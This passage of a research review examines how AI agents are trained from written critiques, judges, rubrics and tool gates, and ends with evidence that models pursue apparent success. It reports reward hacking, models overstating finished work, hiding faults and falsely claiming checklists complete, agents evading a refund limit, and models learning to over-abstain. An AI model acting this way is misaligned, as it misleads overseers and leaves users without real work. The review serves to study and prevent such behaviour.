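Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the feedback to find the tokens that need to change. In their method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), the model first attempts a task and receives feedback f. The same model then reads the task and the feedback, and calculates how probable it now finds each token of the original attempt. The copy that has read the feedback is called the teacher, and the one that has not is the student. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's by minimising

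L = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, hₜ) ‖ π(· | x, f, hₜ) )

where hₜ is everything the student wrote before token t. The update does not change the teacher's side of the comparison. In effect, each possible next token gets the advantage

log [ π(token | x, f, hₜ) / π(token | x, hₜ) ]

In one example, the student writes a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n". The teacher's probabilities differ from the student's mainly on the tokens that set the end of the range. If the student gave the wrong token a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.2, that token's advantage is ln(0.2 / 0.8) ≈ −1.4. Tokens with the same probability under both get an advantage of zero. This assigns credit to each token without a separate step-level reward model.

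The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and 131 contest problems from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. The feedback consisted of runtime errors and failed tests from the environment. The teacher also saw a correct solution if the model had produced one in another attempt. SDPO raised accuracy from 27.9 to 48.8 per cent, compared with 41.2 for GRPO, and needed a quarter as many attempts to reach GRPO's final accuracy. However, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, point out that the same 131 problems were used for training and evaluation, with some tests held back. The comparison with GRPO is still fair, but it does not show how well either method handles new problems.

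Hübotter and colleagues also varied what the teacher could read:

| Information given to the teacher | Student's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Errors and failed tests | 39.9 |
| The model's own successful attempt | 42.6 |
| Both | 48.3 |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 44.5 |

Error messages alone did about as well as GRPO, so most of the advantage came from combining them with a working solution. Showing the teacher the failed attempt made the teacher more likely to repeat it.

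Error messages are most useful when the model has never solved a problem, because SDPO can learn from them even when GRPO has no successful attempt to reinforce. On problems that the model rarely solved even in 64 tries, SDPO found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling.

In other tests, the environment returned only a pass or fail, and SDPO used the model's successful attempts in place of written feedback. Across science questions and tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2 per cent and GRPO 66.6. The tool-use task, in which the model must produce the correct call from a description of the tools, is the closest to an agent's work. On this task, SDPO scored slightly higher than GRPO with Qwen3-8B (68.5 against 67.7) and lower with Olmo3-7B (62.1 against 65.0).

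The method also depends on the model's ability to work out its mistake from the feedback. SDPO did worse than GRPO with the small Qwen2.5-1.5B. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) used SDPO on GPU programs, and success fell from 30.4 to 26.3 per cent when error reports and other test results were added. The three runs with this feedback ranged from 18.8 to 35.6 per cent, so the evidence of harm is weak, but there was no sign of a benefit. The paper suggests that written feedback adds little when the environment already gives a detailed score, such as how fast a program runs.

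### Rewriting the text and leaving the model alone

Reflexion (2023), an early method, uses written feedback without training the model. After a failed attempt, the agent writes a note about what went wrong and reads it before trying again. Because the model's parameters don't change, the lesson lasts only as long as the note stays in the prompt.

*Feedback Descent* (2025) extends this idea to a long search for a better piece of text, such as a prompt, the code for a drawing or the written formula of a molecule. An evaluator compares each new candidate x with the best one so far, x*:

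E(x, x*) → (p, r)

Here p is 1 if the new candidate is better and 0 otherwise, and r explains why the winner is better and how to improve it. A language model reads the accumulated explanations and writes the next candidate. The method therefore optimises p, a one-bit score, and uses the explanations to decide what to try next.

Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with two molecules that might bind to a protein. One scores 5.04 overall and the other 4.24, but the higher-scoring molecule binds less strongly. Chemistry software reports that this molecule lacks a basic amine, a chemical group that helps the other one bind. A sensible next step is to add a basic amine, which could not be worked out from the scores alone. Feedback Descent needed 3.8 times fewer binding simulations on average than REINVENT, a reinforcement-learning method designed for molecules. Feedback Descent also outperformed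 GRPO on four prompt-writing tasks and was competitive with GEPA, which has a language model revise prompts after reading about their failures. Software provided the feedback on molecules, and a model provided the feedback on drawings by critiquing them visually.

An agent can also store what it learns as instructions for later tasks. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *NLPG*, do this for agents made of several modules, which might write a search query, retrieve documents and compose an answer. The method's full name is natural-language policy gradients, but it calculates no mathematical gradient. When the benchmark's checker fails a run, a critic model works backwards from the answer and writes a correction for each module that it considers responsible. The corrections are then ranked by

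w = share of runs supporting the correction × failure weight × critic's confidence

where the failure weight is 1 for a failed run. A correction supported by 6 of 40 runs, with a confidence of 0.8, gets 0.12. One supported by a single run gets at most 0.025. The modules receive the highest-ranked instructions, but only after the revised set has improved results on held-out tasks. In one case, an instruction to be specific led the agent to replace "musician" with "guitarist".

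The comparison with other methods covered multi-step questions, instruction following and fact checking. The average scores were:

| Method | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| GRPO | 39.3 | – |
| GEPA, better of two versions | 51.1 | 59.4 |
| NLPG | 59.0 | 63.3 |

GRPO improved the starting model by only 1.1 points, far less than in most of the experiments described earlier, so the lead over GEPA is the more informative result. Removing the written corrections lowered accuracy on the 150-example instruction-following test by 5.3 points, or eight answers, so the size of their contribution is uncertain. Benchmark checks established that a run had failed, but the feedback's explanation of the failure was a model's opinion.

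### Does the bias towards style survive?

A written critique preserves more of what the critic noticed than a score does, but it also preserves the critic's preferences. The formula for the feedback-conditional policy shows how this could affect a refund agent. Suppose half of its runs end in a proper refund, a quarter in an invented one and a quarter in an honest failure.

One critic reads only the closing message. It writes "handled the request well" after 90 per cent of the runs that claim a refund and 10 per cent of the honest failures. Another checks the customer's account and writes "the refund arrived" only when it did. Multiplying each run's original share by its chance of receiving the chosen feedback, then rescaling the results to add up to 100 per cent, gives:

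| Run | Before training | Conditioned on "handled the request well" | Conditioned on "the refund arrived" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper refund | 50% | 64% | 100% |
| Invented refund | 25% | 32% | 0% |
| Honest failure | 25% | 4% | 0% |

Even without giving a score, a critic that reads only the agent's message makes false claims of refunds more common and honest reports of failure rare. Checking the account removes the problem because confident wording alone can't get favourable feedback.

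SDPO can pass on a critic's preferences too. If the feedback is "sound more confident", the teacher will probably favour more confident wording and the student will learn to use it. *MulFeRL* (2026) shows that SDPO can run on this kind of opinion, using SDPO with critiques written by GPT-4o as a baseline. Liu and colleagues likewise warn that their stored instructions may preserve or amplify biases in the data or in a model's output.

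A direct test would give a critic a known style preference, then compare training on its written feedback with training on its scores, while measuring the correctness of the agent's work separately. None of these studies did this, but some of their results are relevant.

Luo and colleagues found that their model readily follows comments about style. When the critique in the prompt called the answer correct but mentioned superfluous code, 74 per cent of the model's answers to a set of mathematics problems contained code, compared with 23 per cent under a wholly favourable critique. Accuracy was also lower, at 53.9 per cent compared with 68.5 per cent under the favourable critique. When critiques praised concision, the model wrote shorter answers to match, the critic praised them, and training on these answers made the next ones shorter still. Training became unstable until the researchers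 removed critiques that mentioned length. A preference about style can therefore distort training even when the training objective contains no reward.

Luo and colleagues also report that GPT-5-nano gave their model lower scores than the GRPO model during training, although the two were about equally accurate on the benchmarks. They take this as a sign that their method avoids reward hacking, which is plausible because only the GRPO model was trained to raise the score. But they did not examine why the GRPO model scored higher, and the reason could be clearer explanations or superficial polish.

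Correct feedback can also change a model's style in a harmful way. Kim and colleagues gave SDPO's teacher full solutions to mathematics problems. On a sample of 100 problems, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote about 13,000 tokens per answer without the solution and 1,900 with it. Its use of words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" fell from 183 per answer to 9. A model given the solution has little need to express doubt, but the student learns to write the same way without being given the solution.

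SDPO training with these solutions lowered the model's score on AIME24, a set of competition problems, by about 40 per cent. GRPO raised it slightly, from 54.7 to 56.0. To test how the way answers are written affects performance, Kim and colleagues trained the original model on 800 of its own correct answers. Answers written without help left its score at 51.0, while answers written with the solution in view lowered it to 20.2. Penalising words of doubt during GRPO training also reduced performance, though by less than SDPO did. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, found that training on answers without expressions of doubt made models worse at correcting their own mistakes.

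The effect depends on the tasks. In chemistry, where training and test questions came from the same six types, SDPO made answers shorter and more accurate. The damage appeared when the model had to solve unfamiliar mathematics problems. These experiments show that a confident style can spread through training even when no critic prefers it. They measured doubt during reasoning, not what an agent tells a customer, so they do not show that SDPO causes false claims of success.

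Written feedback can also make a grader less susceptible to style. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on pairs of responses for which people had written a short reason for their preference. The student model learned from a teacher that could also read this reason. On a test where the judge has to favour accuracy over persuasive presentation, a 30-billion-parameter judge trained this way scored 78.5 per cent, compared with 71.8 per cent when the same model was trained with a variant of GRPO that rewarded only the correct verdict.

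However, accuracy on one set of mathematics comparisons fell from 87.4 to 81.4 per cent. Hong and colleagues improved the method by ignoring the 70 per cent of tokens where the written reason had most increased the teacher's certainty. The judge then used a wider range of criteria and scored 79.2 on the test of whether it preferred accuracy to presentation and 84.2 on mathematics. The reasons still need to identify what made one response better. If people had preferred the more polished response and given polish as their reason, the same method would probably have taught the judge to prefer polish.

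### Harm from feedback without training

Feedback can also push an agent towards harmful behaviour while it is running, even though the model's parameters do not change. Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, calls this in-context reward hacking, where repeated feedback raises both the proxy objective and harmful side effects. In one experiment, GPT-4 revised tweets over several rounds to make them more engaging. They became more engaging but also more toxic, even when the prompt told the model to avoid toxic language. When the experiment was repeated with Claude 3 models, the problem was worse in larger models.

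Factual feedback can have side effects too. Pan tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in ToolEmu, an environment with simulated tools. Both models could use error messages to recover from failed actions, but they took more unsafe actions as they tried to get around more errors. Similarly, if an airline agent's refund tool reported that a payment was over the limit, the agent might split the refund into two smaller payments to complete its task, even though the limit was there to make it ask a person for approval. The agent would be treating the limit as an obstacle to its goal instead of part of the goal, even though the error message was accurate and no critic had rewarded the agent's style.

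These models are several generations old, so the results do not show how often current agents behave this way. Pan recommends evaluating agents over more rounds of feedback, with more types of feedback loop and with unusual observations. A test that stops after the first response would miss side effects that develop as the agent revises its work.

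## Can checks and judgments cover each other's gaps?

An end-state check gives the same score to an agent that falsely claims to have issued a refund and one that admits it failed. A judge that reads only the closing message can't tell the false claim from a report of a real refund, so it scores them the same. Because the two methods miss different errors, developers often combine them. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* describes a trend towards rewards with several layers, because the more reliable sources of reward are harder to extend to new tasks. Whether combining them helps depends on the formula used.

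### Sum, product or penalty

The table gives the scores of the four refund runs under three combined rewards. The first averages the check and the judge. The second multiplies them together and then by a gate, which is 1 if the record of tool calls shows that the agent confirmed eligibility and 0 otherwise. The third leaves out the judge and compares the agent's claim with the end state. It is 1 for a correct claim of success, 0 for an admitted failure and −3 for a false claim.

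| Run | Check | Judge | Equal-weight sum | Product with rule gate | Penalty for false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper refund | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Unchecked refund | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0 | 1 |
| Invented refund | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 | −3 |
| Honest failure | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

Both runs get 0 from the check, so the sum favours the invented refund over the honest failure whenever the judge has any weight. If every attempt in a group fails, a small weight doesn't even reduce the effect, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which restores the gap to full size.

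The product removes the reward for lying, and the gate separates the proper refund from the unchecked one. But every attempt that fails the check or the gate now scores zero, so the agent learns nothing from a group in which all attempts fail, and the gate makes such groups more common. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 40 per cent of the time, but only 9 per cent of the time without breaking a rule. The gate then raises the chance that all 8 attempts in a group score zero from 2 to 47 per cent. On tasks that the agent has mastered, when every attempt passes the check and the gate, only the judge's score varies, and GRPO magnifies any small preference for style in that score.

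Only the penalty, of the three, ranks the honest failure above the invented refund. If all four runs are in one group, the average reward is −0.25, so the honest failure ends up slightly above average and the invented refund far below it. The penalty doesn't apply to the run that skipped the lookup, because the customer did get the refund. If a true claim earned a reward of 1 only when the agent also passed the gate, and 0 when it broke a rule, the proper refund would rank first, the invented one last, and the other two would be tied.

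### When a claim of success pays

The size of the penalty determines how sure the agent should be before it claims success. Let q be the chance that the refund went through, given everything the agent has seen. Claiming success then earns on average

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−3) = 4q − 3

while admitting failure earns 0. The claim pays only if q is above 0.75. For a penalty of λ, the average is (1 + λ)q − λ, and the threshold is

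q > λ / (1 + λ)

To set a threshold t, a developer therefore needs a penalty of t/(1 − t), which is 9 for a threshold of 90 per cent and 99 for a threshold of 99 per cent.

An agent can often do better than guessing by looking up the booking again. At q = 0.75, claiming success without looking earns 0 on average. If the lookup always shows the true state, the agent can claim success when the refund is there and admit failure when it isn't, which earns 0.75 on average. Under a plain success reward, the lookup increases the reward only if the agent then repairs the failure.

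Researchers have mostly studied this kind of reward on questions with known answers, where the model can say "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that test instructions include the threshold t and the penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. *TruthRL* (2025) uses a similar reward in training, with 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. In a group with one abstention and one made-up answer, this reward favours the abstention, whereas a binary reward gives both −1.

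With GRPO, however, the size of the penalty often makes no difference. He, He and colleagues (2026) show in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty's size in any group with only two different rewards, so a false claim gets the same advantage whether the penalty is 3 or 30. Training on such groups still discourages false claims, but it provides no information about the threshold. Only groups with all three outcomes preserve some of that information, and these were rare in their experiments. They think this explains why an earlier attempt to teach one model many different thresholds failed.

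They solve this by subtracting the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation. A penalty of 99 can then dominate training, so they also multiply all three rewards by (1 − t)ᵇ, which leaves the threshold unchanged, and raise b from 0 to 1 during training. At b = 1, a correct answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. For a threshold of 75 per cent, these rewards are 0.25 and −0.75, a quarter of those in the refund example.

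The resulting 4-billion-parameter model abstained more often when the prompt asked for higher confidence. Averaged over eight benchmarks, it abstained on about 19 per cent of questions when asked for 10 per cent confidence and about 49 per cent when asked for 90. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 per cent, which was still below the 90 per cent requested. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which trains with the same reward as the b = 1 version, explains that this limitation arises because the rule gives the model an incentive but does not ensure that it knows its own chance of being right.

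A model can also learn to abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention collapse" under fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions most influenced what the model learned about abstaining, and abstaining always scores higher in such groups. This can lead to behaviour like that of Shopify's Sidekick, which learned to explain why it could not help.

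A higher reward for admitting failure makes giving up more attractive. If an admitted failure earns 0.2 instead of 0, the confidence needed to claim success rises from 75 to 80 per cent, but an agent that doesn't try also earns 0.2. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for "I don't know" can significantly reduce wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

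These studies trained models to answer questions, so they don't show that the same reward would make an agent report its own actions truthfully. An agent's claim is also harder to score. Advani's phrase search could not classify every closing message, and an agent trained with such a search as its scorer could learn to write vague messages. Requiring the agent to record "success" or "fail" in a fixed field would solve the classification problem.

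Errors in the check also matter more. If the check wrongly fails a share e of correct work, an agent that is certain it succeeded receives an average reward of 1 − 4e for saying so. When e is above 25 per cent, that average is negative, and the penalty trains the agent to deny its own successes.

### Blocking a forbidden action

The gate in the product reward acts after the run ends. A developer can instead put a gate in front of the tool, which blocks a forbidden refund before it happens. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested this in *Reason Less, Verify More* on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench. Before the agent changes a booking, a short program reads the database and the proposed tool call. It either allows the call or rejects it with a reason, after which the agent can try something else.

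The four gates block ineligible cancellations, wrong baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to any record the agent has not read. They target failures in which the final database is wrong but no tool has returned an error, so neither the agent nor its operator has any warning. These made up 78 per cent of the failures examined.

With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the gates raised the success rate from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent over five runs of each task. Fifteen further runs of each task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8 to 43.1 per cent. The share of tasks that the agent solved in all of the first five runs rose from 8 to 26 per cent. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something, as one would expect if the gates caused it. On one task, where the customer lies to get a cancellation, the gated agents succeeded in all 16 attempts, against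 at most 1 of 16 without the gates, because the gate checks the booking instead of relying on what the customer says.

GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent. This gain is less certain, because its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points and nobody has repeated the test. The test does show that a much stronger model still attempted forbidden changes.

The benchmark's end-state program measured these gains. The gates do not use that program, and no model was trained, so no model could have learned to exploit the gates or the program. But the same people wrote the gates from the airline's policy and tested them on tasks governed by that policy, without holding any back. They also did not test whether repeating the rules in the prompt would have worked as well. Part of the gain may come from the reasons returned when a gate rejects a call.

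Gates add no model calls, but someone has to write and audit each rule. Reddy and colleagues compared every blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution. The reference solution also avoids all 161 calls that the cancellation gate blocked, but only 2 of the 42 that the baggage gate blocked, so the baggage gate mostly blocked correct work. The researchers credit the cancellation gate with nearly all of the improvement. Yet removing it from a set of five gates lowered success by only 2 points, so its share of the 12-point gain is unclear.

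The gate that requires the agent to read a record first is the one that would stop an unchecked refund. Removing it from the set of five raised success by 3 points, but that result understates the gate's value. The end-state score misses an unchecked refund whenever the booking qualifies, so it reflects all the harm from wrongly blocked calls but only part of the benefit of the lookups.

A blocked agent also does not always recover. On one task, GPT-4o-mini kept hitting the same gate and failed all five times. On three tasks, GPT-5.2 did worse with gates than without. Gates added nothing in the retail domain, where the tools already reject most forbidden calls, and a mistake in one retail gate blocked corrected attempts that the tool would have accepted. Gates can also enforce only rules that a program can check from the database and the call, such as "Do not cancel within 24 hours of departure",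 so they cannot enforce a rule like "be fair to the customer".

### Judges that look for themselves

When a rule can't be written as a program, a judge still has to decide, but it need not rely on the agent's account. False success is rare in τ²-bench's telecom tasks, where the customer can check the system, which suggests that having someone other than the agent check the state may help. Two groups have trained judges to gather evidence.

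Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a judge to write and run Python code while it compares responses. If the instruction was to write exactly 200 words, the judge can count them. About 26,000 examples with known preferences supplied the reward, which is a product:

R = correct verdict × (0.1 + 0.9 × valid format and tool use)

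The judge receives a reward of 0 for a wrong verdict, 0.1 for a right verdict with faulty code or formatting, and 1 for a right verdict without such faults. It therefore gets no reward for running neat code if it then chooses the wrong response.

Across seven benchmarks, the trained judges beat other reasoning judges by up to 6.4 per cent when scoring single responses and up to 7.7 per cent when comparing two. These figures measure agreement with reference preferences, so they do not show how training on the judge's scores would affect a policy. Xu and colleagues also discouraged tool use on safety and general helpfulness questions by giving the judge full reward only if it ran no code. This saves time, but it leaves the judge relying on reading for the questions where style has the most influence. Code can check a calculation or a word count, but it can't confirm that a refund arrived unless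 the judge has access to the airline's database.

*VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a judge that kind of access for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The judge reads the task, the agent's actions and the latest screenshots, then lists what must be true for the task to count as done and marks each item as satisfied, violated or unresolved. A second model, the probe, opens files and menus on the same computer to settle the unresolved items. The judge can use the probe at most twice.

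Access alone was not enough. When the task was to add notes to every slide of a presentation, an untrained GPT-5.4 judge asked for a comparison of every slide and never reached a verdict, even though one slide without notes is enough to prove failure. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the judge on desktop tasks for which a program had recorded the true outcome. Not using the probe increased both the reward for a correct verdict and the penalty for a wrong one. An inconclusive verdict scored lowest.

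| Judge | Desktop | Mobile | Web | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots only (ZeroGUI, 4B) | 71.5 | 73.0 | 51.0 | 65.2 |
| With probe, untrained 4B | 73.7 | 73.5 | 61.5 | 69.6 |
| With probe, GPT-5.4 with examples | 81.4 | 66.3 | 58.5 | 68.7 |
| With probe, trained 4B | 82.0 | 77.5 | 62.8 | 74.1 |

The numbers are percentages of verdicts that agree with the benchmark's program. The trained judge's training included no mobile or web tasks, and its probe used about half as many tokens as the probe with GPT-5.4. The trained judge was wrong about more than a third of the web tasks. The real error rate may be higher, because Wang and colleagues kept only runs whose outcome stayed the same when they replayed them six times.

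They then froze the judge and used its verdicts to train a 4-billion-parameter agent with GRPO. The benchmark's programs, rather than the judge, measured the result. Success rose by 3.21 points overall (9 more tasks out of 280) and by 5.40 points (4 more out of 74) on tasks that involve several applications, none of which the agent had trained on. The measure was pass@4, which counts a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeds, so it does not show whether the agent became more reliable. Still, researchers have rarely trained an agent on a better-informed judge's verdicts and checked the outcome independently.

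Probing takes time after every attempt. It can also alter the end state it inspects, so each one can be examined only once. The probe's instructions forbid it from finishing the agent's task, but a misplaced click could still save a file the agent had left unsaved.

*SmartSnap* (2025) has the agent collect the evidence instead. The agent learns both to do the task and to put together a small set of evidence that the task is complete, so the judge has less to read. On AndroidLab, a benchmark of phone tasks, this reduced the work needed for verification and raised the success rate. The risk is that an agent rewarded for convincing a judge can choose evidence that leaves out its mistakes. A screenshot of the refund confirmation is better evidence than a sentence about it, but it would not show that the agent skipped the eligibility check. A developer could limit this risk by having a probe look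 for counter-evidence in a random sample of runs.

### Making a rubric harder to exploit

Many tasks have no environment to probe. The quality of a medical answer, for instance, depends on the text itself, so developers have tried to improve the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step. Every attempt at a question is graded on the same remaining criteria, so the scores are still comparable. The judge grades the whole rubric in one call anyway, so the method adds almost no overhead.

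A formula suggests why this might help. If each criterion is dropped with probability f, a response's lead over its group keeps the same average, apart from a constant factor, but becomes noisier. The variance of the lead is

f(1 − f) × Σ (weight × lead on that criterion)²

If a response leads by 1 point and f is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5 when the lead comes from a single criterion and 0.16 when it comes from ten criteria worth 0.1 points each. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a less dependable reward than broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and do not claim to have shown that it is the cause.

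They trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and graded them with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs at least 20 times as much and comes from a different company. The test questions and their rubrics also differed from those in training. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's best score from the stronger judge and its average score over the last third of a 600-step run.

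| Training | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slows the decline but does not stop it. In science, the score fell 16 points from its best with half the criteria dropped, compared with 22 points for the full rubric. The best scores hardly differ, so a developer who could stop training at the right moment, perhaps with the signal that Mahmoud and colleagues propose, would gain little from dropout. It mainly helps those who can't tell when to stop. In medicine, dropping 60 per cent of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none.

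Dropout also leaves most of the judge's errors in place. After 600 steps with half the criteria dropped, 35 to 38 per cent of all criteria were ones that GPT-4o-mini credited and the stronger judge rejected, compared with 42 to 43 per cent with the full rubric. Because both judges grade against a list of criteria, neither score would reveal a fault that the test rubrics omit.

The smaller gains may be chance, since Yang and colleagues ran nearly every setting only once. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, which they trained twice with half of the criteria dropped. Those runs scored 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 for training on the full rubric. Results also varied for a refinement that drops similar criteria together, so that a near-duplicate can't keep rewarding the same trick. Its reported advantage of 2.8 points in this setting comes from the later pair of runs,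 while in the earlier pair it was 1.1 points worse. The strongest evidence for the method is the largest model's 7-point gain in science.

A different approach is to repair the rubric before training starts. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model attack each rubric by writing a response that meets every criterion but fails the task. One response names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A quality judge that can't see the rubric must confirm that the fault is serious. Another model then rewrites the rubric so that the response loses points, and a reviewer checks that the valid criteria remain. The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three without an accepted change.

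The first test of the rubrics used pairs of responses where the better one was known. Repair raised average accuracy over nine test sets from 70.1 to 77.1 per cent, compared with 74.0 for the best competing method. When the attacker described possible faults instead of writing a response, accuracy was only 71.7 per cent. Repair barely increased the number of criteria.

They then trained three small models with GRPO on rubrics for 2,000 real user questions. Models trained on repaired rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, but the gains over unrepaired rubrics were often modest. On length-corrected AlpacaEval, repaired rubrics raised the win rate from 18.2 to 24.3 per cent for the weakest model, but only from 41.7 to 42.4 per cent for the strongest. In the two comparisons they lost, a rival method scored slightly higher before corrections for length and style but lower after them, which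 suggests that the repaired rubrics rewarded presentation less.

Here the final grader was less independent than in the dropout study. GPT-4.1-mini graded the responses during training and GPT-4.1 graded the finished models, so a preference shared by the two would raise both scores. This is less worrying because repaired rubrics also did better in tests on medical questions with criteria written by physicians, although GPT-4.1 applied those criteria too. The researchers describe their evidence against reward hacking as indirect, since they did not track wrongly credited criteria during training. The repair also relies on one model to write the attack, confirm the fault and revise the rubric, so a fault that this model can't detect would survive every round.

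### Judges that change along with the policy

A rubric repaired in advance covers only the faults that the attacker thought of. The alternative is to update the grader as the policy finds new faults, as WebRL and ARCO do for agents. *Rubric Armor* describes two ways to do this with rubrics. One compares the policy's latest responses with reference responses and derives new criteria from the differences. The other, called EvoRubrics, trains the rubric-writing model alongside the policy. Both can respond only to behaviour that the policy has already produced, so a trick may earn reward for some time before a new criterion catches it. They also add work to every training step, whereas a repaired rubric can be reused throughout.

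Updating the judge makes progress harder to measure. A higher score from a fixed judge at least means that the policy does better by the same standard. If the judge changes, the score can rise because the judge has become more lenient, or stay flat while the work improves because the judge has become stricter. If the judge learns only from its own verdicts, it and the policy can also drift towards the same mistake.

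The probing judge in VeriCUA suggests a way to keep such a system tied to real outcomes, because its training labels came from programs that checked those outcomes. A developer could include some tasks with reliable checks in the agent's training and keep training the judge on the agent's newest attempts at them. Wang and colleagues did not test this, since they kept their judge fixed while the agent trained. A fair test would also need a second set of checked tasks that neither the judge nor the agent trains on.

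## Do current models pursue the appearance of success?

An agent that learns from graders who can't check its work should get better at making the work look done. Most of the experiments described so far tested this on small open models whose training the researchers controlled. For the strongest commercial models, outsiders have to rely on users' experience, developers' own reports and tests that count how often models cheat. Anthropic has also deliberately trained models to cheat to see what else they learn.

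### One researcher's experience with Claude

The most detailed account from a user is *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in April 2026 and based mainly on his work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models often stopped early and said they had finished, played down problems, and made sloppy work look good. They did this mostly on tasks that were large, difficult, outside ordinary software engineering, or hard to check with a program.

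In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to make a code base asynchronous, so that the program could do other things while it waited, and to allow interruptions at various points. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. It added no interruptions and tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because the code they covered had not changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it replied that it had not.

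Greenblatt often saw models fail to mention a fault until he asked about it, at which point they usually admitted it. One model ran a script to set up new computers and reported that the task was done, although the script had printed errors. Another merged several attempts at a task without pointing out that one of them had scored well by blatantly cheating. Greenblatt writes that he had not seen Anthropic's models lie in an obviously intentional way. Yet when he required a model to state that it had completed a checklist before it could stop, it sometimes falsely said that it had.

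A second copy of the model could review simple work fairly well. On harder work, persuasive write-ups misled the reviewer, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told it which kind of cheating to look for. The runs that cheated and overstated their results achieved less but looked better, so reviewers' ratings could be a poor guide to real progress. Advani's judges were similarly misled by confident closing messages.

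Greenblatt calls the pattern apparent-success-seeking, meaning that a model tends, across many kinds of task, to make itself appear to have performed well, possibly at the expense of other objectives. He suspects that the behaviour comes from a jumble of habits that scored well in training, and does not think that the models have a coherent hidden goal or sabotage work deliberately. He expects that the main cause is how developers grade work that is hard to check. He guesses that training rewarded models for skipping the parts where they might visibly fail and for not mentioning that they had skipped them.

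Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose an agent gets the hard part of a task right 40 per cent of the time. The grader gives 1 to work that looks complete and 0.5 to work with a visible gap. If every failed attempt is visible, trying the hard part scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 on average. Skipping it and saying so scores 0.5. Skipping it silently scores 0.85 on average if the grader notices only 30 per cent of the time. Skipping silently scores higher than an honest attempt whenever the grader is less likely to notice the omission than the agent is to fail. The advantage is therefore largest on hard tasks with weak graders, which is where Greenblatt saw the problem.

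He gives about a 70 per cent chance that within a year the behaviour he described will be much rarer, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models. He gives about a 45 per cent chance that it will almost completely disappear. Both forecasts apply to tasks that are as hard for future models as his tasks were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. But he thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.

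This evidence is one expert's experience with unusual uses. Greenblatt often ran agents unsupervised for long periods on tasks near the limit of their ability, and he expects much less trouble in ordinary interactive programming. He did not count successes and failures over a fixed set of tasks, and he says he often could not tell whether a problem came from bad incentives or lack of skill. He had also heard that OpenAI's coding agent Codex oversold its work less but was less competent on loosely specified tasks.

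Other users have met the same problem. *Your AIs don't do what you want* draws on more than 3,000 examples of reward hacking in real use, ranging from small annoyances to losses of thousands of dollars. These examples cannot give a rate, because nobody collected the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes a more systematic study of transcripts from real coding sessions by the research organisation Transluce. It found high rates of overselling and of attempts to weaken review, and rated nearly 2 per cent of the transcripts as severe. These findings and Advani's counts of false success suggest that overselling is not limited to Greenblatt's projects, although his may show it at its worst.

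### What developers report about their models

Developers usually release a model with a system card, which describes its abilities and safety test results. Greenblatt says the cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 would lead a reader to expect very well-aligned models, meaning ones that do what their developers and users intend. He attributes part of the difference between that picture and his own experience to his unusual use, and part to Anthropic tuning its models to the measures it tracks. He thinks commercial incentives to understate problems may explain some of the rest.

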